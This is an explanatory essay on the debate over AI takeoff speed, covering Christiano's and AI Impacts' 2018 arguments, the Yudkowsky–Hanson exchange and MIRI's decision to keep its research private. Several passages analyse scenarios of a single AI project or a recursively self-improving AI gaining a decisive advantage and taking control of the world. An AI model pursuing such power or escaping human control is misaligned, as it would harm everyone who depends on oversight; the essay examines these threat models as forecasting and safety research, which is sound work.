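# MIRI's private research after 2018 and the declining presence of fast-takeoff views in AI safety

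## Fast and slow takeoff, and who expected which by early 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued since the 2000s that such an AI could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. In a 2018 strategy update, MIRI described AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe and said its goal was to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment before that point. It also announced that it would keep most of its results internal from then on.

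Over the following years, the expectation of a sudden leap in AI became much less common among people who work on AI safety. Some may have changed their minds because of arguments or evidence. Others may have entered the field without ever hearing the view defended by someone who held it. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the view was, since "fast takeoff" has meant several things, and who held it at the start of 2018.

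### Why the speed matters

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, puts the end of the period at an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the number of years until AGI arrives. For example, someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still expect takeoff to last only a weekend.

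Scott Alexander explains why the difference matters so much in practice in his 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, people notice that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test systems a little below human level and see how they respond, and governments have time to prepare. In a fast takeoff, conventional opinion may still put transformative AI thirty years away on the eve of its arrival. Theorists then have to develop alignment theory beforehand, without trial and error on weaker systems.

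Takeoff speed also affects who controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and its owners might control the whole outcome. That is alarming, but it means a single careful team could get things right without persuading a legislature. A gradual takeoff involves markets, ministries and rival companies, so nobody is in a position to steer it, though there are many chances to influence it. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more they should work on being able to shape government and corporate policy.

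MIRI's work fits the fast side of this division rather well, since it was largely theory done years ahead of the systems it was meant for. This does not prove that MIRI chose the work because it expected a fast takeoff. In the 2018 update, MIRI also argued that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, and someone could believe that whether they expected a fast or a slow takeoff.

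### Four claims in one word

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls the scenario that people commonly discussed "a decade or two ago", in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little computing power and advances by recursive self-improvement, meaning that the AI improves its own design and each improved version does the same. Barring a technical breakthrough, the resulting AI does not care about humans at all. Both enthusiasts and critics called this "foom", after the sound of something expanding suddenly.

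That view combines at least four claims that can be held separately. One is about how much clock time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this measure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes, hours or days.

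Another concerns discontinuity, which means departure from a trend rather than speed as such. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run prospects of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. Later writers often used this definition. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. For example, one advance in computer chess in 2007 was equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps.

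A takeoff can be very fast without being discontinuous. If each improvement in AI makes the next one come slightly sooner, no single step breaks the trend, yet progress may soon become too fast for observers to keep up. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later forum post, tries to distinguish fast progress from discontinuous progress because writers often conflated them. Alexander uses the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year to show how the same history can look smooth or abrupt. The 5-to-15 year yields a minor paper, while the climb from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, so whether there was a jump depends on whether one plots IQ or consequences.

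Another question, concentration, is whether one project pulls away from the world or the whole economy speeds up together. *New report*, the outline of a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, poses it as a choice between a "local" foom, confined to one project, and a "global" one. AI Impacts connected concentration to discontinuity, suggesting that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to overrule everyone else, arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the blog post announcing AI Impacts' list of arguments, the writer thought that a takeover of the world could happen without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely.

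The last part is catastrophe, which Yudkowsky kept separate from the rest in 2008. When Robin Hanson treated the dominance of one competitor as a threat in itself, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could still be thoroughly benevolent if it had the right values. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik expected a soft takeoff in which many sectors of society change together, but still gave serious thought to what a rogue AI would do once it controlled the Earth. Someone who stops expecting a sudden leap may therefore still expect catastrophe, and a fast-takeoff pessimist, who expects both, needs separate support for each belief.

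### A test in terms of world output

In the February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the definition that came to dominate the later argument. The essay's abstract contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes with no such four-year doubling before it. This definition does not refer to human-level machines.

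The test depends on the order of events. Any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided output does not shrink in the other three years. To meet the test, the four-year doubling must therefore finish before the one-year doubling begins, so that the world experiences a period of extraordinary growth before the even faster growth starts.

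Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. Alexander's essay gives the present doubling time of world output as about 25 years, which is a little under 3% growth a year. Slow takeoff therefore includes a period in which the world economy grows nearly seven times as fast as it does now. If that pace held for 25 years, output would rise about 76-fold instead of doubling.

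A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense can still happen within a few years. If the growth rate starts near 3% and doubles each year, to about 6, 12.5, 25, 50 and then 100%, the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling every year in only five years. This counts as slow because output has already multiplied by about 2.2 in the four years before the first annual doubling. If the growth rate instead triples each year, passing through roughly 1, 4, 11 and 33% before it reaches 100%, output rises by only about 56% over the four preceding years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Growth accelerates smoothly in both cases. Both "slow" and "fast" takeoffs involve upheaval, and "slow" does not imply that institutions will cope.

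The terms had also changed meaning since Bostrom's book. A three-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be moderate on Bostrom's scale but could easily be slow on Christiano's. Someone who moved from "fast" to "slow" between 2014 and 2018 might have changed their forecast or only adopted the newer definitions.

World output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. It doesn't capture who owns the AI or whether anyone survives, and an AI system could in principle become dangerous before it had sold much. But predictions about world output can be checked, unlike most statements in the earlier debate.

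### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, held that earlier debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mainly in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Dai and Crowley, records that the two argued it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and that Hanson returned to it in a 2014 post. In 2013 MIRI published a book containing the 2008 posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

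In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such periods of rapid mutual improvement do occur but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy by much.

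The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thought. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, which was about as good a start as UberTool could have had. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones a gifted team can supply, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks, and single winners dominated the spread of farming and industry far less than that of the first forms of life. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to easier copying and shared standards.

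Hanson also listed factors that affect how far one competitor can dominate the rest. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added others, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. A better computer mouse does little to make its inventor cleverer, but a better AI can itself invent the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term "recursivity", and that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of people with tools. Much of the later argument depends on this disagreement, because the economic record is a poor guide to what comes next if intelligence is the special input that improves itself, but the best guide available if intelligence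 is just another set of tools.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on speed than the labels suggest. Yudkowsky expected the leap to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, although Alexander's essay gives the range as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains, and thought an economy of such machines might double in months. He was the gradualist mainly because he expected the change to be spread over many owners.

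Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public six years later, but it did not settle on one speed. The book traces machine intelligence past human level to a "crossover", where the AI itself provides most of the input to further progress, and then to the combined abilities of all humanity. The reading-group guide treats the shape of Bostrom's curve as an example, not a prediction. But Bostrom did not treat the three speeds equally. He wrote only that a slow takeoff could not be excluded, and gave far more attention to what would follow if a single project got ahead. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from MIRI's 2019 summer fellowship, he also thought that a slow takeoff should be fairly safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve alignment. A reader could finish the book thinking that the fast scenario was the one worth worrying about,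 even though Bostrom had not forecast it.

### A field of four teams

The field therefore had no consensus in early 2018. Christiano and AI Impacts published their cases against a sudden leap within a day of each other that February, and Christiano remarked then that lots of people in the AI safety community held strongly opposing views. This was one well-placed person's impression rather than a count. Alexander reports that Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when the argument resumed years later.

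The alignment community was tiny in 2018. MIRI counted only three dedicated teams besides itself working on the technical problems: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This count doesn't show how many people were on each team, and it excludes researchers at other institutions, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Still, MIRI was one of the four teams and had published the standard record of the case for fast takeoff. In a field that small, a few dozen recruits with different assumptions could shift the average opinion a long way even if nobody changed their mind.

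Much of the reasoning had never been published. In the post announcing its list of arguments, AI Impacts called the debate disappointing "in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind" and said a written summary seemed worth making because the evidence was so often in personal conversations.

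## The February 2018 essays against fast takeoff

AI Impacts published its list of arguments on 23 February 2018, and Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* the next day. AI Impacts asked how often any technology jumps far ahead of its trend, then went through eleven reasons for thinking that AGI might be an exception, saying for most of them what evidence would change its mind. Christiano argued for gradual change and then tried to rebut the usual objections. AI Impacts called the matter an open question, and Christiano said that he did not feel he understood the fast-takeoff view and suspected that his list was missing its core arguments.

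Yudkowsky did not go through Christiano's essay heading by heading until September 2021, in a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Several of the best objections to the essay come from that log, so readers in 2018 did not have them in this form.

### Worse versions come first

Christiano's main argument has two premises. First, a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. Second, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, weaker systems would transform the world before anyone built the most powerful one. Annual economic growth, for example, would pass through 30% on its way from 3% to 3,000%. Christiano thought history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest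 exception. He added that he would be pretty persuaded if the case for a leap in AI were anywhere near as strong as the case for a leap in nuclear weapons.

The problem with Christiano's argument is that "slightly worse" can describe either a system's design or what it can do. Hardly anyone denies that AGI will have predecessors with nearly the same design. But his conclusion requires predecessors with nearly the same effect on the world, and similar designs do not guarantee that. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added only a little to existing AI technique yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

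AI Impacts offered a reason to expect gradual change in the things people care about, even where technical progress is jumpy. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires just above 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one just below. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the new gun costs so much more that its value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit this to some extent, since explosive power per unit of mass jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it. AI Impacts said it did not know how well the evidence supports the theory. The theory also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. A laboratory that cannot tell which design change will produce general intelligence cannot spend more on that change in advance.

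Another difficulty is that for world output to double over four years before it doubles in one, the weaker AI must arrive years ahead of the stronger one and spread through the economy. Yudkowsky expected laws and bureaucracies to prevent that spread. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour barely speeds up vaccination. Christiano granted part of this in the same exchange. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. His forecast of a slow takeoff therefore depends on how readily people adopt AI as well as on how AI improves.

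### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are separated by little evolutionary time and have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a modest change to the brain made that much difference, a modest change to an AI design might also make a large difference.

Both essays reply that evolution did not select for the ability to build reactors. AI Impacts wrote that it selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and doubted that humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. Skill at technology was a by-product, and could change abruptly because nothing was steadily improving it. AI developers, by contrast, will aim for usefulness from the start, so on this view an AI with roughly the capacity of a chimpanzee would be far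 more useful than any chimpanzee. AI Impacts also suggested that humans may owe their success more to language and the sharing of inventions than to superior individual minds.

This reply weakens the analogy without showing that AI will be different. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds genes a few at a time, so if humans acquired so many abilities at once, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make a very wide range of abilities possible. That is a fact about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers might find such an addition early or late. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small adjustments, might follow a more gradual path than evolution did, but he saw no reason to treat that path as the default.

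In 2018, a reader raised a different version of the argument, which compared humans with each other. People of average intelligence have brains about the same size as the mathematician John von Neumann's, but are much worse at making technology. Christiano answered that if human differences come largely from harmful mutations and similar defects, they are weak evidence about how hard it is to improve an AI. He then tried an analogy with running speed, in which von Neumann was like someone who runs about 50% faster than an ordinary person, and looked up how long the land speed record had taken to rise by each successive 50%. It went from 40 miles an hour in 1898 to 60 in 1899, 90 in 1904 and 135 in 1922, and reached 450 in 1964. The increases came much faster than he had expected, and he said the analogy now seemed to undermine his own point. He still thought the argument could at most double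 the odds of a fast takeoff.

### A missing insight

Another argument is that general intelligence may depend on one key idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". AI would stay weak until somebody found it and then become strong very quickly. AI Impacts listed some reasons to think such an idea exists. Evolution found intelligence relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all the ones needed for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning might even be the key idea already, in which case only hardware and adjustments are missing.

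AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things but large jumps are still rare, so simplicity cannot be enough to cause one. Christiano added that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights, and he asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples. He also applied the reasoning to universality, the ability of a system to keep learning until it reaches arbitrarily high capability. If universality is very useful, he argued, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it as soon as they can, and the first universal systems will be weak. He suspected that researchers could already build one if they tried, but it would be very slow.

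Yudkowsky answered the request for examples with fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 is a good example because the original AlphaFold was not good enough to displace other ways of determining protein structure, and its successor was good enough to start doing so. But Yudkowsky observed that neither had yet had much impact on the real world. Apart from fission, the examples from recent history are better evidence of jumps in technical performance than of jumps in wealth or power, which Christiano's claim was about.

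Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal systems would be weaker than humans. But he objected that Christiano's argument needed a much more specific kind of AI, one general enough to double the world economy in four years but which nobody could scale up during those years into something that ends the world. They disagreed largely about whether AI would pass through this middle range, and for how long. Christiano expected AI to spend years in it because developers would be looking for useful systems at every level of ability. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had presented a special assumption as the normal case.

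### Self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement was the centre of Yudkowsky's case against Hanson in 2008. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It said it would take the argument seriously if quantitative models of the relevant loop pointed to very fast growth.

Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In the discussion after his essay, he also pointed out that the economy already contains a similar feedback loop, because output pays for better technology and better technology raises output. By the time an AI can work out that it should design better chips for itself, people will already be working as hard as they can to improve those chips with weaker AI systems.

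Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops do not behave this way. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in the factor can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away, so a series of steadily improving AI systems could cross a similar threshold without much warning.

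The arithmetic supports a sharp threshold but not necessarily a fast takeoff. With a factor of 1.001, doubling takes about 690 generations. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but an AI that needed a week to produce each improved version would take more than thirteen years to double. A fast takeoff therefore needs either very short generations or a factor well above one. Yudkowsky argued for speed on the grounds that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI systems in about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argued that a new process should overtake an old one when the two are moving at about the same speed, so AI should overtake human researchers while it still takes something like a year to double its impact. After that, the doublings might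 shorten to six months and then three.

### Spare hardware

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than it would take to run AGI, but nobody yet has the right program. Whoever finds the program can immediately run thousands of copies, or a much larger version.

AI Impacts compared copying a new AI onto many machines with releasing a better audio player. The new player can spread to millions of machines at once, but nothing dramatic happens because each already has one that is only slightly worse. Ease of copying may enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one. Christiano argued similarly that if some sum could train an AI able to take over the world, then spending half that sum six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile, since the owner would have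 collected six months of enormous profits.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects hardware alone to cause a leap. It is weaker against someone who also expects a missing insight, because the hardware overhang then determines how much difference the insight makes when it is discovered. AI Impacts accepted that if human-level software arrived in 2018, it might spread quickly to a lot of hardware. It denied only that such software could arrive without an earlier jump in something else. Yudkowsky doubted that spending would rise smoothly, since a company might decide to put $100 million into scaling up an AI only after an exciting result, and the slightly worse system before it might not have excited anyone. Christiano's point about profits also assumes that the owners of the earlier system could control it well enough to make money from it. AI Impacts left the question of jumps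 in hardware itself to a section it had not yet written.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

Both essays rely heavily on the claim that large jumps are rare. AI Impacts had been gathering evidence on this since at least 2015. *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), also from AI Impacts, describes the research as the work of several people over a number of years. Katja Grace, who led the project, published the results in April 2020.

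The researchers measured jumps as the 2018 piece did, in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump large if it exceeded a century and robust if it did not depend much on how they calculated it.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events with large, robust jumps across 37 technological trends, and another five with robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project updated that same month, counts 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps. According to a forum digest of the case studies, *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean, and the second, in 1866, represented another 1,335. Messages had previously travelled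 by ship, and ships had improved so slowly that any substantial gain in speed equalled centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

Ten jumps of more than a century in 37 trends does not sound like an extremely low rate, but it probably overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers mostly looked at cases that somebody had suggested for seeming discontinuous. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an outside post, tries to correct for this by starting from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had big jumps. It assumes that a third of the 12 would survive closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and says that this might still be too high.

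The 8% figure estimates the share of technologies that ever have such a jump, which might come at any point in a technology's history and in a measure with little social importance. For takeoff, the relevant probability is that of a jump right around AGI in something as broad as economic or military power, and the initial estimate for that should be lower than 8%. Whether to raise it depends on the arguments about chimpanzees, insights and feedback loops, which a count of past inventions cannot settle.

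The study seems to have left some people thinking that discontinuities are rarer than it found. AI Impacts updated its 2018 piece in May 2020, a month after Grace's results, but the text still referred to the "extremely low base rate" of large discontinuities. One forum reader who went back to the findings about two years later had remembered them as "discontinuities barely happen at all", and was surprised by how many the researchers had found.

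### What MIRI said in 2018

Yudkowsky posted quick comments on Twitter about the AI Impacts piece. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, copied them to LessWrong with remarks by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and warned that they were not a proper response to either essay.

Yudkowsky wrote that the piece raised the level of debate by a lot, that many steps in its argument needed more detail, and that he hoped to write this up soon. He did not see how pointing out that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability answered the observation that hominids got better at it so quickly. He also found it hard to tell how AI Impacts was using the history of technology. It might be treating average rates of progress as evidence about how effort turns into results, or it might be putting AGI in a class with other inventions and then demanding unusually strong proof from anyone who thought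 AGI was different.

The complaint about proof is partly fair. In several of its counterarguments, AI Impacts argues roughly that many technologies share a given feature and large jumps are rare, so the feature seldom causes large jumps. That is reasonable if nobody knows how AGI will work, but it does little to help a reader judge whether a particular mechanism would operate. Yudkowsky did not describe a mechanism in these comments either, or mention Christiano's main argument.

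Soares, speaking generally and not about the two essays, said that in his experience people who attached the word "discontinuity" to his views had usually misunderstood them. He thought AI systems able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but this was not the central disagreement. In his view, different groups will build AI in different ways, and each system will have its own curve of improvement. Some curves will be very steep early on, just as Google's search engine improved steeply when it went from not working to working a little. Soares expected that a new system would sometimes overtake everything humans know in a single afternoon, soon after its builders got it running. He cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, as a redesign that learned along a qualitatively steeper curve than AlphaGo. For Soares, the question was whether most progress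 comes from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones.

Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous system. A jump during the training of a single system mattered to her only if it left that system far ahead of its predecessors. By this definition, a new AI that overtakes all human knowledge in an afternoon is a huge discontinuity. Soares had clarified his position, but he had not given a reason to think that such a system would arrive without slightly less impressive ones before it. AI Impacts had already said that it would expect more jumps in AI if AlphaZero turned out to be a substantial leap on a measure that people had previously worked to improve. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero was such a leap, and Soares did not provide evidence that it was.

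In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Bensinger came closer to identifying the central disagreement. He thought that MIRI and Christiano disagreed mostly about whether AGI would be preceded by an early form that was nearly as good in every strategically relevant ability, and less about whether takeoff would take months or years. The question about an early form of AGI also divides the two sides over chimpanzees and missing insights. Bensinger did not argue for MIRI's answer to it.

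One reader wrote that Christiano's essay, especially the section on chimpanzees, had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff. Another, who already knew Christiano's position, moved the opposite way. They found the written case less convincing than they had expected and planned to explain why later.

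## MIRI's private research programme, 2017 to 2020

In February 2018 Yudkowsky hoped to write up his objections to AI Impacts' arguments soon. Nine months later, MIRI announced two separate decisions. It would keep most of its research results private, and it would put research ahead of outreach and exposition, so explaining its views was no longer a priority. The announcement went out under Soares's name, though several colleagues wrote parts of it. Readers mostly discussed the privacy decision, but the change of priorities mattered more for the takeoff debate, because a rule about technical results did not stop anyone at MIRI from explaining why they expected AI to advance suddenly.

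### The research that began in 2017

MIRI published an outline of its strategy in 2017, which Bensinger later quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). In it, MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a long period of stability to choose such a future without rushing, and somebody would first have to end the danger that AGI destroys everything. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with an early AGI that could safely carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks and was no more capable than those tasks required. Only a well-run project with a large lead over its rivals would have time to build one carefully, and its developers would need to understand how the system solved problems internally. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of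 several years, so it wanted developers to start from designs that people could understand, and hoped its research would make that easier.

This plan relies on one project getting well ahead, which is one of the claims people usually group under "fast takeoff". The plan does not require a takeoff that lasts only days.

In its 2017 research programme, MIRI looked for new low-level foundations for optimisation, the process by which a machine searches for good solutions, to replace gradient descent. The new method had to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but transparent and easier to align from the beginning. It did not have to match existing machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that the algorithms would not be able to sort cat pictures any time soon. MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that could be very transparent, and experimenting with deeper alignment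 problems than any previously put into software. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares used infinity as an example. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were muddled about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but a student today can learn the answer that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought everyone, including himself, was still similarly muddled about words like "optimisation" and "aiming", and that nobody could safely direct a very powerful AI while using such vague concepts.

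He was optimistic about the programme. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to fail soon, and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually let them tackle every basic alignment problem.

### Why MIRI kept its results private

Under the new rule, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because doing so would have a specific safety benefit. Soares gave several reasons for the rule, but said he was trying to convey his beliefs, not to give an argument that would convince any rational person.

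MIRI kept its research private partly to work faster. It thought that AGI might arrive before anyone understood how to align it, and that its researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He thought MIRI's results were at the stage of Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines. He had often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the motives behind them, and concluded that they were not getting much benefit from the papers.

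MIRI also kept its research private because it feared helping others build more capable AI. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why this risk was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a result like that would be safe. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could not predict which of the two its own results would resemble, and might not find out for years.

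The argument from haste is strongest if AGI is close. But Soares acknowledged that the danger of helping capabilities research matters less in that case, because new theory would have little time to influence how people build AI. He answered this objection by saying that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not feel comfortable with a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. Neither argument depends on how fast takeoff will be.

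The most unusual reason for the new rule was that many researchers had begun to avoid having insights about alignment, because they knew such insights might also help capabilities and assessing that risk took effort. The rule let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before sharing it more widely. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and took their brainstorming further at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that the ideas would stay private. This evidence comes from the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not describe any comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the announcement, David Manheim wrote that people in biosecurity face a similar problem, since talking publicly about how to prevent an attack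 might give somebody the idea of carrying one out.

### The costs MIRI foresaw

MIRI listed five drawbacks of secrecy and expected them to be substantial. It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers. It would do less to speed up the work of people elsewhere and would get less feedback from them. Donors would have less evidence for judging it, and it would face social and logistical burdens. MIRI planned to work hard on the recruiting problem, mainly through workshops and similar programmes. Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and he expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks more or less in full.

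Commenters on Bensinger's post quickly found examples. One, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Another pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not researchers yet, and tested their interest in the field by reading MIRI's work. He suggested posting even rough scraps once MIRI was confident that they were safe. A third doubted the programme itself. He argued that any model that can classify pictures of cats will be very complicated, whatever method produced it, so he was sceptical that a different kind of model would avoid the problem. An open research group could have answered him by showing how its method dealt with complexity.

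MIRI's five drawbacks did not include losing influence over what the rest of the field believed. Ben Pace came closest to raising this in the comments. He thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. None of the twelve comments mentioned takeoff.

### Putting research ahead of explanation

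The announcement's statements about how MIRI would spend its time did affect the takeoff debate. MIRI wrote that it was not trying to make the field of machine learning take AGI safety more seriously, or aiming at any other form of influence or persuasion. In a footnote, Soares said that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing, and that the change was for them "to not be making it a priority to attempt to explain" their thinking. MIRI had also been encouraging its researchers to worry less about whether their published work appealed to a wide audience.

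MIRI gave two kinds of reason for this. First, it thought that most research activity motivated by concern about AGI already went into outreach or building up the field, so one more group working directly on the technical problem would do more good. Second, Soares believed that scientists and engineers had begun to take AI risk seriously only after its main proponents were thinking clearly enough to stop talking nonsense about it. In his account, conversations on the subject went in circles in 1998, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid this by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On this theory, a small group should clarify its concepts before trying to persuade anyone, because muddled concepts persuade nobody and good ones spread rapidly.

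This theory may well be right about alignment, where MIRI thought the concepts were still missing, but it fits the takeoff debate less well. By the end of 2018 the main positions had already been published, and Christiano and AI Impacts had set out arguments that could be answered point by point. MIRI could have replied without waiting for a new theory of optimisation. Unanswered arguments also keep persuading people, so a group that stops arguing for several years may return to find that its audience's assumptions have changed.

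One objection is that technical results and opinions about takeoff can't be separated so sharply. A detailed case for a sudden leap would describe a mechanism, such as an insight that makes a weak system strong, and describing that insight in detail would tell AI developers what to look for. The rule might therefore have discouraged people from making the best version of the argument. But it would not have affected most of the material in the 2018 dispute, such as chimpanzees, nuclear piles, the economics of slightly worse products, or how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about similar things in public for years, and Yudkowsky used examples of this kind when he went through Christiano's essay in 2021.

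People connected with MIRI also continued to discuss strategy publicly. A participant in its 2019 summer fellowship published a post on how to define fast takeoff. In its report on 2019, MIRI (2020) says that staff member Buck Shlegeris gave a talk at Stanford on his personal cruxes for working on AI safety, and that he and his colleague Evan Hubinger both appeared on a podcast about alignment. If MIRI had a ban on sharing strategic opinions, it did not enforce it. The people who held back were mainly Yudkowsky and Soares, who were also leading the private research.

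### A strategy paper that waited four and a half years

The history of *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* shows how strategic writing could remain unpublished without anyone deciding that it was too dangerous. MIRI's 2017 strategy outline listed what it would want from a project building AGI, including strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a willingness to prioritize alignment highly. MIRI said no existing project met all these conditions and promised to say more about them later. A reader recalled this promise in the comments on a short follow-up, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, which explains why developers should give an early AGI as few abilities as possible.

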